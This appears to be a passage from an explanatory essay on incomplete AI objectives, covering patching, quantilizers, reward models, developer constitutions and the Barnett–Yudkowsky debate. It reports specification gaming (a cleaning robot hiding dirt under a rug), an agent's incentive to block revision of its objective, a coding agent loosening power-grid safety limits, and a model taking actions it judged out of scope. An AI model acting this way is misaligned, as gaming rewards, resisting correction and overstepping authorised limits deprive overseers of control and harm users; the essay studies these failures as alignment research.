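The coffee robot's designers may not need a complete list. They could name the vase and the cat, watch the robot for a month, and add whatever else it damages. People already write laws, contracts and software this way. Legislatures amend tax laws when accountants find loopholes, and software companies release patches for as long as they sell a product. People mostly manage with the first versions, even though they are incomplete.

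Even a short list can provide much of the benefit. In the recommender example, four variables share a budget. If the designers name only one of them, full optimization leaves utility at 10. Utility is 14.1 if they name two, 17.3 if they name three, and 20 if they name all four.

Some omissions do no harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* holds that incompleteness alone doesn't make a specification unsafe, because safety depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. A specification fails the paper's test if any plan that scores highest on the written objective would be unacceptable to people. In a kitchen with no narrow gap, a coffee robot's objective passes without a term for the vase. Even a robot whose objective fails may do no damage if a locked door or a missing permission stops it.

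The same analysis shows that if the written objective scores every plan within ε of its value to people, the agent's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best plan. This is because the objective can score the best plan up to ε too low and the chosen plan up to ε too high. The largest error in the coffee robot's objective is 60 seconds, so its choice could be up to 120 seconds worse than the best plan. It was actually 58 seconds worse. When designers revise an objective, they therefore need to reduce its largest error among all the plans the agent could choose.

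### When does revision guarantee an improvement?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model to include a human who checks on the robot at regular intervals. At each check she sees every state the world has passed through and can keep the proxy objective, replace it, or switch the robot off. She can still name only *J* of the *L* variables at a time.

Regular checks aren't enough by themselves. However short the interval between checks, the robot could destroy a large amount of an unnamed variable for a tiny gain in a named one. By Proposition 3, the human therefore can't guarantee anything better than no gain, which she gets by switching the robot off immediately.

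Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unnamed variable only as far as it must to raise the named ones, and wastes none of the resources this frees. An efficient recommender can still cut diversity, but only to get more revenue or engagement.

If the robot is efficient, the human should name the variables with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility per unit of the shared resource. Theorem 3 applies when *J* variables have strictly higher sensitivities than the rest. The proxy is human utility with the unnamed variables fixed at their present values. Within some region around the present state, any move by the robot that raises this proxy also raises utility, because it shifts resources to variables that yield more utility per unit. The region is limited because the sensitivities change as the robot changes the state.

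In the recommender example, a small increase in a variable at level *s* raises utility by 1 and cost by 2*s* per unit of increase, so the variable's sensitivity is 1/(2*s*). The table assumes that the system takes equally from diversity and well-being.

| Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | Sensitivities | Utility | What the human should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.07, 0.07 | 16 | Name revenue and quality |
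| 3, 3, 6.4, 6.4 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.08, 0.08 | 18.8 | Keep the same proxy |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 20 | Switch the system off |

Proposition 4 links such steps together, showing that utility keeps rising as long as the robot can't leave the current region between two checks. This depends on the robot's speed multiplied by the time between checks, so a robot that works ten times as fast needs checks ten times as often. The proof also implies that the region shrinks as the sensitivities get closer together, so the guarantee requires more frequent checks near the end.

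Suppose the recommender moves at a steady speed and takes ten days to reach (5, 5, 5, 5). By day 20 it is at (7, 7, 1, 1), and all the utility gained has been lost. An owner who checks every week sees on day 14 that the recommender has gone too far, while utility is still about 19.3. An owner who checks every month finds diversity and well-being at zero and utility at 14.1, lower than at the start.

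The guarantee can also stop applying early. If the system takes everything from diversity and nothing from well-being, it reaches about (4.1, 4.1, 4.1, 7), where utility is 19.4. Three variables now tie for the highest sensitivity. If the human can name only two of them, she can no longer use Theorem 3 to find a proxy that would help.

Proposition 5 avoids this problem by combining revision with a rule that the robot must hold every unnamed variable fixed. At each check, the human names the variables to which utility is most and least sensitive. From (1, 1, 7, 7), she could name revenue and diversity. The robot moves both to 5, and utility rises to 18. She then names quality and well-being, and moving those to 5 raises utility to its maximum of 20. Under the model's assumptions about diminishing returns, this process always converges to the best possible utility. But the robot must be able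 to leave unnamed variables alone, and impact penalties only approximate this ability.

### What the human has to see

The results for an efficient robot depend on four conditions:

- The robot wastes nothing. Current agents often fail this condition, for example by forwarding the wrong email.
- The robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks.
- The human sees every variable that matters and knows how much it matters.
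- The human can still replace the objective or switch the robot off.

The third condition limits the theorem most. To find the *J* most sensitive variables, the human has to rank all *L*. The model restricts how many variables she can name to the robot, but not how many she knows about. The theorem therefore helps when the list is too long to write into an objective. It doesn't help with a variable nobody has thought of, because she can't rank it.

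Suppose the recommender's owner tracks revenue, quality and diversity but has no measure of community well-being. When she sees diversity fall, she adds it to the objective. The system settles at about 5.8 on each of the three variables she tracks, and well-being goes to zero. Utility is 17.3, compared with 14.1 without the revision. Everything she measures looks balanced, so she has no reason to revise again.

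### Repairing a known omission

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a fix in a simulated room of 25 cells, four of which contain dirt and one a bin. A cleaning robot can vacuum one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward counts the cells where a sensor detects no dirt, while the true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

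A small neural network trained for 500 episodes on the proxy learned to cover dirt. In its final test, it covered two units and delivered none. Osei then added a penalty of 2 for each unit covered, which outweighed the one point the robot gained by covering it, and the same penalty for each unit the robot was still carrying at the end of the episode. After 800 episodes, the new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four units.

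With the repair, the gain in the sensor's count equals the number of units delivered plus the number of penalized events, because every unit that disappears from the sensor's view is either delivered, covered or still in the robot when the episode ends. If a designer stopped every episode before a second penalized event, deliveries could never fall more than one short of that gain. Osei hasn't yet tested such a limit.

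The experiment is weaker evidence. The second agent had 300 more episodes of training, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which the first agent didn't get. In an earlier version, new data overwrote the demonstrations during training and the agent's performance fell back towards that of the unrepaired one, so the penalty alone was probably not enough. Osei says that the final agent neither concealed nor abandoned dirt, but the recorded penalty count of 1, with no covering, implies that it was still carrying a unit at the end. Osei also lists the two agents' gains as two and three, although both started in the same room and finished with the same sensor score.

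The guarantee holds because the robot has six possible actions and the designer could work out every way for dirt to disappear. If the robot could also push dirt behind the bin, where the sensor can't see it, the sensor's count would rise without a delivery or a penalty.

Osei knew the flaw before training began. A more realistic repair starts from behaviour that somebody dislikes. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe the usual practice. A designer writes a proxy, trains an agent, watches what it does, and edits the proxy by hand. They suspect that this can eventually work but is slow and takes expertise that many people lack, so they automate it:

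1. Train an agent on the current objective.
2. Show a person pairs of runs, one by this agent and one by a safe reference agent, such as an earlier system, and ask which is better.
3. Fit a correction to the answers, add it to the original proxy, and repeat.

When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the score of the worse run rather than raise the score of the better one. This helps with omitted variables because they tend to make an objective overrate harmful plans. In the coffee case, the owner would see one run that ends with a broken vase and one that doesn't, and the correction would lower the score for driving through the gap. No one has to add the vase to the objective by name, but the owner does have to notice that it broke.

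In the environments that Pan and colleagues used to study faulty proxies, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons. But a program simulated the judge, generating answers from the true reward with some noise, so the answers could reflect every omitted variable, even one as hard to observe as political cost.

### The nearest strategy that is still allowed

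*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, argues that patches will keep failing. In its example, programmers tell an AI to make people happy and then forbid it to give them heroin. The AI is likely to find another drug or trick that works almost as well, so the programmers forbid that too. The patched system seems acceptable until it gains new options, and then it finds a plan very close to the forbidden one that the rule doesn't cover.

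According to the article, an AI forbidden from using one plan is likely to switch to a similar one when three conditions hold. First, the AI searches for anything that meets its criterion, so whatever made the forbidden plan attractive also makes similar plans attractive. Second, the domain is too rich for people to describe all those similar plans. Third, people can't state exactly what they value in that domain. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because anyone can check the other eight squares and see that none is equivalent to the centre. Chess doesn't meet the third, because its rules define a win exactly. A legal system meets all three. After a government bans a profitable scheme, businesses often switch to one that barely complies with the new law.

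That comparison also supports the view that a revised partial list can be enough, because countries with imperfect tax laws still collect taxes. Patches can cover more than the case that prompted them. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that people who fix chatbots usually know the system well enough to write a "semi-general" patch. For example, after the robot breaks a white vase, nobody would write a patch that protects only white vases.

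The number of revisions needed depends heavily on how general each patch is. Suppose 100 harmful plans score higher than the best harmless one. If each patch removes a single plan, the designers need 100 rounds. If each removes a tenth of the remaining plans, fewer than one is left after 44 rounds. But an upgrade that gives the agent new tools can add harmful plans faster than the designers remove them, and the existing patches may have been written without those tools in mind.

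*Nearest unblocked strategy* favors giving an AI a list of approved strategies over a growing list of forbidden ones. If a strategy is missing from the approved list, the AI only misses an opportunity. But the AI would also have to wait for approval before using a helpful strategy that nobody had thought of.

### Harm that comes before the revision

Each round of patching begins with a failure, so the harm from this approach depends on how bad the failures are. If each of the 44 rounds carries a 1% chance of something irreversible, the chance of at least one such event is about 36%. That risk would be acceptable if the worst outcome were a broken vase, but not if the agent ran an electricity grid.

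*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives the example of a coding agent that loosens a power grid's safety limits to reduce outages. The paper grants that designers can typically patch an objective to rule out any failure they have identified, and that no single bad outcome is inevitable, but argues that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance. Revision can therefore make up for an incomplete list only when people survive the failures and can learn from them.

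Waiting for more information can still make the designer's task far easier. In the paper's toy case with random labels, a designer who could wait until the label was drawn would need information only about that label. With a million labels, this would reduce the information needed from at least 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits. But the agent would also have to wait, instead of acting as soon as it knows what is possible. The paper suggests that agents ask the designer about outcomes they are unsure of, but it does not settle when continual updating would avert a catastrophe.

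An agent may also have a reason to prevent the revision. Suppose the coffee robot expects to make 1,000 deliveries, and its owner is about to add the vase to its objective. After the change, the robot would take the detour and lose two seconds on each delivery, so blocking the change is worth up to 2,000 seconds under its present objective. *Nearest unblocked strategy* says repeated patching might end well by producing an AI that keeps checking new plans with its users, hides nothing and lets programmers edit its goals, but advises against relying on this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that such an incentive is conditional. A different objective might favour cooperation, and a trained system may not act on the incentive at all.

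### Searching less hard

Designers can buy time for revision by making the agent a weaker optimizer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* supports this with Goldilocks' Law, the result that a sufficiently limited agent can improve on the present even with very little information about what people want. The agent starts from a base distribution over plans, which in the theorem covers the best plans available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or people's preferences. It then chooses new probabilities to maximize

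λ × (expected proxy score) − (divergence from the base distribution)

The divergence is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the solution is a Boltzmann optimizer that starts from the base distribution and has power λ. Raising λ slightly above zero helps if, on average over the base distribution, plans with higher proxy scores tend to be better for people. The theorem doesn't show how to find such a proxy or a suitable λ.

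A quantilizer limits optimization differently. It ranks plans by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q* of the base distribution. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came up with the idea, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced it. Its example of the danger of unlimited optimization is an AI that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective doesn't include avoiding a crash.

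Suppose there are 1,000 trading plans, all equally likely under the base distribution. Of these, 999 are harmless, and their earnings are spread evenly between nothing and $1 million. The remaining plan earns $10 million by crashing the market, which costs other people $20 million.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of a crash | Average profit without a crash | Average result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
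| At random | 0.1% | $500,000 | $490,000 |
| From the top 10% | 1% | $951,000 | $841,000 |
| From the top 1% | 10% | $996,000 | −$104,000 |
| The top plan | 100% | – | −$10 million |

Choosing at random from the top tenth of plans makes each plan at most ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. More generally, if the choice is from the top fraction *q* and omitted variables can only add costs, the expected hidden cost is at most 1/*q* times its average under the base distribution, even if nobody knows what those costs are. This protects variables that the objective doesn't name, as long as harmful plans are rare in the base distribution. A designer who sets *q* still needs some idea of how rare they are and how much harm they could do. The risk also builds up over repeated decisions. If each decision independently has a 1% chance of causing a crash, the chance of at least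 one crash in 100 decisions is 63%.

The loss in performance is small here, since the top 10% of plans earn on average about 5% less than the best harmless one. The loss is much larger when good plans are rare. If only one plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% has at best a one-in-100,000 chance of picking it. *Explained Simply Quantilizers* describes choosing the percentage as a trade-off between effectiveness and risk, and calls quantilizers "just theoretical right now".

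Developers often use a penalty for leaving a base policy to keep a language model close to its pretrained version while they train it further on a reward. Unlike a quantilizer, which uses only the ranking of the plans, an agent with this penalty also responds to how far apart their scores are. In the trading example, with profits measured in millions of dollars and λ at 0.2, the chance of a crash is already 0.7%, but the average profit without a crash has risen only to about $517,000. Including the damage, this is worse than choosing at random, and no other λ above zero beats random choice.

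Changing the proxy solves the problem in this case. If the objective counts any profit above $1 million as $1 million, then at λ = 10 the chance of a crash is about 1% and the average profit without a crash is about $900,000. A designer who hasn't thought of market crashes could still set this cap if they suspected that a tenfold profit would have a hidden problem.

The penalty also needs a good base policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that it can produce a capable language model when the starting model already performs well, and they designed their repair method for settings without a good starting model. Early stopping, which limits how long the agent learns, doesn't need a base policy, but the agent may miss better plans that longer training would have found.

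Revision and weaker search can support each other. Suppose the trading agent chooses from the top 10%, eventually causes a crash, and its owner bans that plan. She might then let it choose from the top 1%, which raises the average profit from $951,000 to about $995,000. But if another crash-causing plan has a one-in-100,000 chance under the base distribution, she has probably never seen it. Moving to the top 1% could raise its chance of being chosen in each decision from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

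## Do learned objectives remove the need for a list?

The trading agent's owner had to think of a market crash before she could ban one, but a language model's training text already describes many. If she asks a current model to make her some money on the stock market, it can probably predict that she doesn't want it to crash the market, commit fraud or sell her house, although she mentioned none of these.

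Developers of language models have largely stopped writing objective functions by hand, with a term for vases and another for each other variable. They train a model on human text and human judgments, and the model then infers the conditions that a short instruction leaves unstated, much as a court fills the gaps in a contract. A common reply to Russell's argument is that this change makes it out of date. But human judgments pass through several steps before they affect what an agent does, and a variable can be lost at any of them.

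### How choices become a reward

Developers often learn an objective from people with a reward model, a neural network that scores another model's outputs. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Take a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and change its last layer so that it produces a single number.
2. Show people pairs of outputs and record which one they prefer.
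3. Adjust the network until the preferred output in each pair tends to get the higher score.
4. Train the agent to produce outputs with high scores.

In the standard version of step 3, the scores *r* predict the chance that a person prefers output A to output B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If the coffee robot's detour scores 3 and its direct route scores 1, the predicted chance that the owner prefers the detour is about 88%. If she picks the detour every time, the fitting widens the gap between the scores. She never has to name the vase, just as people don't have to when they repair a hand-written proxy with comparisons.

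The owner's choices can't show whether a broken vase matters if, in every pair the owner sees, the vase survives both runs or breaks in both. Adding the same amount to both scores for a broken vase doesn't change the difference between them, and the formula depends only on that difference. The choices therefore fit a reward model that ignores broken vases exactly as well as one that heavily penalizes them or one that rewards them.

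Two variables that always change together cause a similar problem. Suppose every training run that breaks a vase also makes a loud crash, and breaking a vase should lose the robot 6 points. A reward model that deducts 3 points for the breakage and 3 for the noise predicts all the owner's choices correctly. A model that deducts all 6 for the noise predicts them equally well, but a robot trained with it loses nothing by breaking a vase silently on a rug. The coffee robot with a microphone had the same fault, but in that case a designer had at least chosen the microphone.

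People also can't express a preference about something they don't see. If they compare the robot's written reports instead of watching it work, a report that leaves out the broken vase may score as well as one from a run where the robot didn't break the vase.

Pretraining can fill some of these gaps. Suppose people have rejected runs that broke plates or tore books, but have never judged a run with a vase in it. A network that already represents damage to someone's belongings as a single feature can fit their choices by penalizing damage in general, which covers vases too. This probably happens in many ordinary cases, but the choices can't confirm it, because a penalty that applies only to plates and books would fit them equally well.

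### A document in place of a list

Developers also describe in ordinary language how they want a model to behave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this in a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI does it in its Model Spec.

A model can write example conversations that follow such a document, and developers can train on those. The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* reported that Anthropic uses its constitution to create synthetic (model-generated) training data. A model can also pick whichever of two answers fits the document better, and developers can train a reward model on these choices instead of people's.

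According to The Decoder, Anthropic's earlier constitution was basically a list of principles, while the new one runs to more than 10,000 words and gives reasons. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) favours good values and judgment over strict rules. Anthropic wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to construct the rules itself, and to find the best action in situations those rules would not account for. Anthropic gives "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a rule that can backfire, because it might teach Claude to care more about following the rule than about helping.

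This is a direct attempt to do without a complete list, but Anthropic admits that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate than rules. It considers clear rules most useful where errors would be severe, among other cases. The blog post *Claude new constitution* describes "hard constraints", fixed prohibitions on some especially high-stakes behaviours. So Anthropic still relies on a short list of prohibitions for some of the outcomes where an omission would do the most harm.

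OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Under the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, instead of just following instructions literally. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several of the spec's examples. In one, a user who mentioned her pregnancy in another conversation asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing a restaurant. The message should refer only to dietary restrictions. In another, a user wants a birthday invitation for his friend Leo, who has recently stopped drinking. ChatGPT should suggest ramen and mini-golf without mentioning Leo's sobriety.

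Neither user states the condition that matters. OpenAI had anticipated both cases, though, so the examples illustrate the intended behaviour but don't show that it extends to cases nobody wrote down. Lawfare similarly argues that a constitution's success depends on whether a lab can train a model to follow both its letter and its spirit in situations the lab didn't anticipate.

Inferring what people want has its own risk. Clubic reports OpenAI's view that models fail in unforeseen situations if they apply instructions word for word, but become paternalistic if they secretly decide what a user really wants. Under the Spec, the model should therefore often ask. In one example, a user wants ChatGPT to use any means to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled, but the airline waives it only for bereaved travellers. ChatGPT must not invent a death in the family. It should admit that it couldn't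 get the fee cancelled and ask whether the user will pay it.

The revision also makes controlling and communicating side effects a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorization, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, calls this a demotion from root level, the highest in the Spec, because users can explicitly override user-level principles. The practical difference may be small. A user could reasonably accept losing her own files to get a job done, and minimizing harm, one of the Spec's five values, still covers other people's files.

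According to CNA, OpenAI told reporters that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals.

### Barnett's argument and the replies

The best-known debate about what language models imply for this problem began before either document. Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in the LessWrong post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that OpenAI's GPT-4 had made one part of AI alignment look easier than MIRI researchers had portrayed it.

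In an essay, Yudkowsky imagines that your mother is trapped in a burning building and you wish to a genie for her to be further from its centre. The genie throws her out of the building. You also cared about her health, but the wish covered only her distance from the centre. Yudkowsky concluded that a safe wish would have to contain all the judgments you would make, and that there are a great many.

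Barnett distinguishes an AI that understands human values from one that gives people a function they can use to tell good outcomes from bad. An AI that only understands those values might lie about what it knows or stay silent. He grants that MIRI never expected advanced AI to lack understanding, but argues that its researchers did expect the function to be hard to obtain. Part of his evidence is a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares about the cauldron agent from *Fantasia*. The first difficulty Soares named was that Mickey Mouse's objective for his broom left out other things Mickey cared about.

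Barnett argues that GPT-4 comes close to providing such a function. People can describe an outcome to it and get a judgment about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He concludes that the complexity of values shows mainly that an AI must learn them, because programmers can't write them out by hand. This is compatible with Russell's argument, since Russell concludes only that fixed, hand-written objectives are unsafe. But if Barnett is right, Russell's conclusion applies to few of the systems people now build.

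Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. Getting an AI to prefer something is a different problem from getting it to predict that thing. In his view, the complexity of wishes matters because developers have no reliable way to give an AI a preference, and an unreliable process is more dangerous when the preference is complicated.

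Another commenter suggested that language models make the target simple again, because a programmer can now write one line that asks GPT what is good. A critic answered that a programmer could write an equally short line that dials a random phone number and asks whoever picks up, and that nobody thinks this would solve the problem. Defenders pointed out that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas developers can build a language model into the system and let it read the whole plan.

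The phone call comparison illustrates that having an adviser doesn't make a machine follow the advice, but it doesn't fit the problem of the missing list well. Suppose the coffee robot sends every planned route to a language model and rejects any that the model classifies as harmful. The robot's designers then don't have to think of vases, and the robot will probably avoid harming the cat and the neighbour's bicycle too.

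However, the robot's objective now depends on the model's judgments, which can be wrong. If the model misjudges one plan in 10,000, a person who asks about a few routes will hardly ever notice, but a planner that submits a million plans will get about 100 wrong judgments. If the planner picks the plan with the highest score, it will most likely pick one that the model has badly overrated. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better than human-level moral judgment. That seems right for an adviser that answers people's questions, but a function that a strong optimizer searches against has to be accurate on the plans the optimizer finds.

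Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, accepts that current language models care about people's preferences. He doubts this will hold for powerful systems, which would also have to avoid caring about competing things, generalize correctly instead of just seeking human approval, and keep working under much stronger optimization. One participant questions whether anyone can tell that GPT-4 merely predicts preferences and has none of its own. This participant treats developers' success in steering its behaviour as evidence about its motivations.

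### Could pretraining supply the missing bits?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* takes the opposite view from Barnett's, claiming in its abstract that its results "apply to any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". That would include reward models and constitutions. If so, a learned objective needs at least as many bits of information about people's preferences as a hand-written one.

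The paper reaches this conclusion by treating everything the designer provides as a message. The message can be computer code, a set of human choices or a constitution, and the agent builds its objective from it. If the objective depends on people's preferences only through the message, it can't contain more information about them than the message does. A better learning algorithm can use more of that information but can't add to it.

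A 10,000-word constitution, at about six characters a word, comes to roughly 60 kilobytes, or 480,000 bits. In the earlier example with an attainability of one in a million, a safe objective needed at least 2.33 million bits. The constitution alone would supply about a fifth of that, even if every bit concerned people's preferences.

But a model also learns from the human text it is pretrained on, so when it reads the word "harm" in the constitution, it can draw on everything it has learned from that text about what harms people. The proof doesn't require the designer to write the message personally, so the pretraining text can count as part of the message. The bound still holds, but it no longer measures how much work the designer has to do.

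If a model trains on ten trillion words and one word in a million adds one bit of information about what people mind, it gets ten million bits, more than four times the minimum. With an attainability of one in a trillion, the minimum is 2.33 trillion bits, so about one word in four would have to add a bit. Pretraining could therefore easily supply enough information in the first case but probably not in the second.

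Text can also lower the minimum, because it describes what is possible as well as what people want. The theorem assumes that, once people's preferences are known, the objective contains no further information about the environment. An objective learned from text breaks this assumption. In the paper's toy case with random labels, if text narrowed a million possible labels to a thousand equally likely ones, the minimum would fall from 2.33 million bits to 2,330.

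These bits help only if they are included in the objective. A model may have learned a lot about what people mind, but if its developers then reward it only for passing software tests, the reward contains almost none of that knowledge. This applies Yudkowsky's distinction between predictions and preferences to information.

A commenter on Barnett's post argues that an objective's complexity should be measured relative to a system that already has a good model of the world. Such a system may need only a short description of "what people would mind", but it may also need only a short description of "what the people comparing outputs would notice". The two objectives agree when people notice every harm. When people overlook a harm and prefer the harmful output, the second objective predicts their choice better, so fitting the reward model to their choices favours the wrong objective. More comparisons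 of the same kind don't help, because they contain the same oversights.

Some of the values that would help most may be rare in human text. One commenter replies to Barnett that developers should want to instil concepts such as low impact, which are not part of everyday human life. Another answers that people do write about these concepts, so a model can learn them. Such writing seems enough for a model to explain impact penalties, but it doesn't settle which changes should count as large.

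The paper's claim to cover all modern objectives is also broader than its theorem, which applies only to objectives that score outcomes. The paper gives training on human actions as an example of an objective that scores actions instead, and language models learn partly by imitating text that people wrote. A developer can also reward a model for asking before it spends money, whatever happens afterwards. The paper notes that developers often deploy the finished model without further learning. Such a model isn't explicitly optimizing an objective, although some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were. The paper leaves the safety of deploying models this way to future work.

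### From knowing to avoiding

For learned objectives to replace a list, three things have to be true:

- A model can predict which side effects people would mind.
- Its training objective gives a higher score for avoiding them.
- The agent avoids them even when causing them would help it finish a task.

There is good evidence that models can predict whether people would mind a particular side effect when asked about it. Barnett relied on everyday experience with GPT-4 rather than a measured error rate, but he offered to bet that near-future systems would judge outcomes about as reliably as people do. Finding a side effect that nobody has pointed out is harder. In the AgentHorizon test, even the best model reviewer missed most of the side effects. A model may correctly predict that people mind duplicate payments and still miss one in a long record.

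Whether training rewards an agent for avoiding side effects depends on what else it rewards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes a coding agent whose reward can combine human preferences, a constitution and a count of passed tests. Suppose finishing a task earns 10 points and a judge that applies the constitution deducts 2 for changing an unrelated file. If changing the file raises the chance of finishing from 70% to 95%, it gains 2.5 points on average, which exceeds the deduction, so training favours the change. If the judge detects only half of such changes, the deduction must be more than 5 points to discourage them. This objective includes the side effect but penalises it too little to outweigh its advantage, which varies from task to task. Some of the rewards in use also leave side effects out, as in the AppWorld test that accepts a duplicate payment request.

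The evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the study of office tasks with traps, the agents avoided unauthorized changes in more than 90% of runs when the request was unambiguous. They had no complete list of changes to avoid, so this result supports learned objectives. On ambiguous tasks, however, they often acted without asking, even though their instructions explicitly covered that situation.

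The same problem has affected a release decision. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems finds it difficult to balance persistence against staying in scope. A stronger reward for finishing may have outweighed the penalties for side effects, but OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

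Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards. The institute found that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway. The model sometimes gave the excuse that nothing explicitly ruled the action out. A longer list of forbidden actions might have removed that excuse, but it would not have made the model give more weight to the limits it had already recognized.

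Developers can look for where a failure occurs by testing the same side effect in several ways. For the flight-change fee, they could first ask the model whether the user would mind if it invented a death in the family. They could then check whether the reward model scores an honest failure above a successful lie. Finally, they could give the agent the task and see what it does when the airline refuses. If the agent lies even though the model answered correctly and the reward model scored honesty higher, adding fake bereavements to a list of forbidden actions would probably still leave it free to fake an illness.
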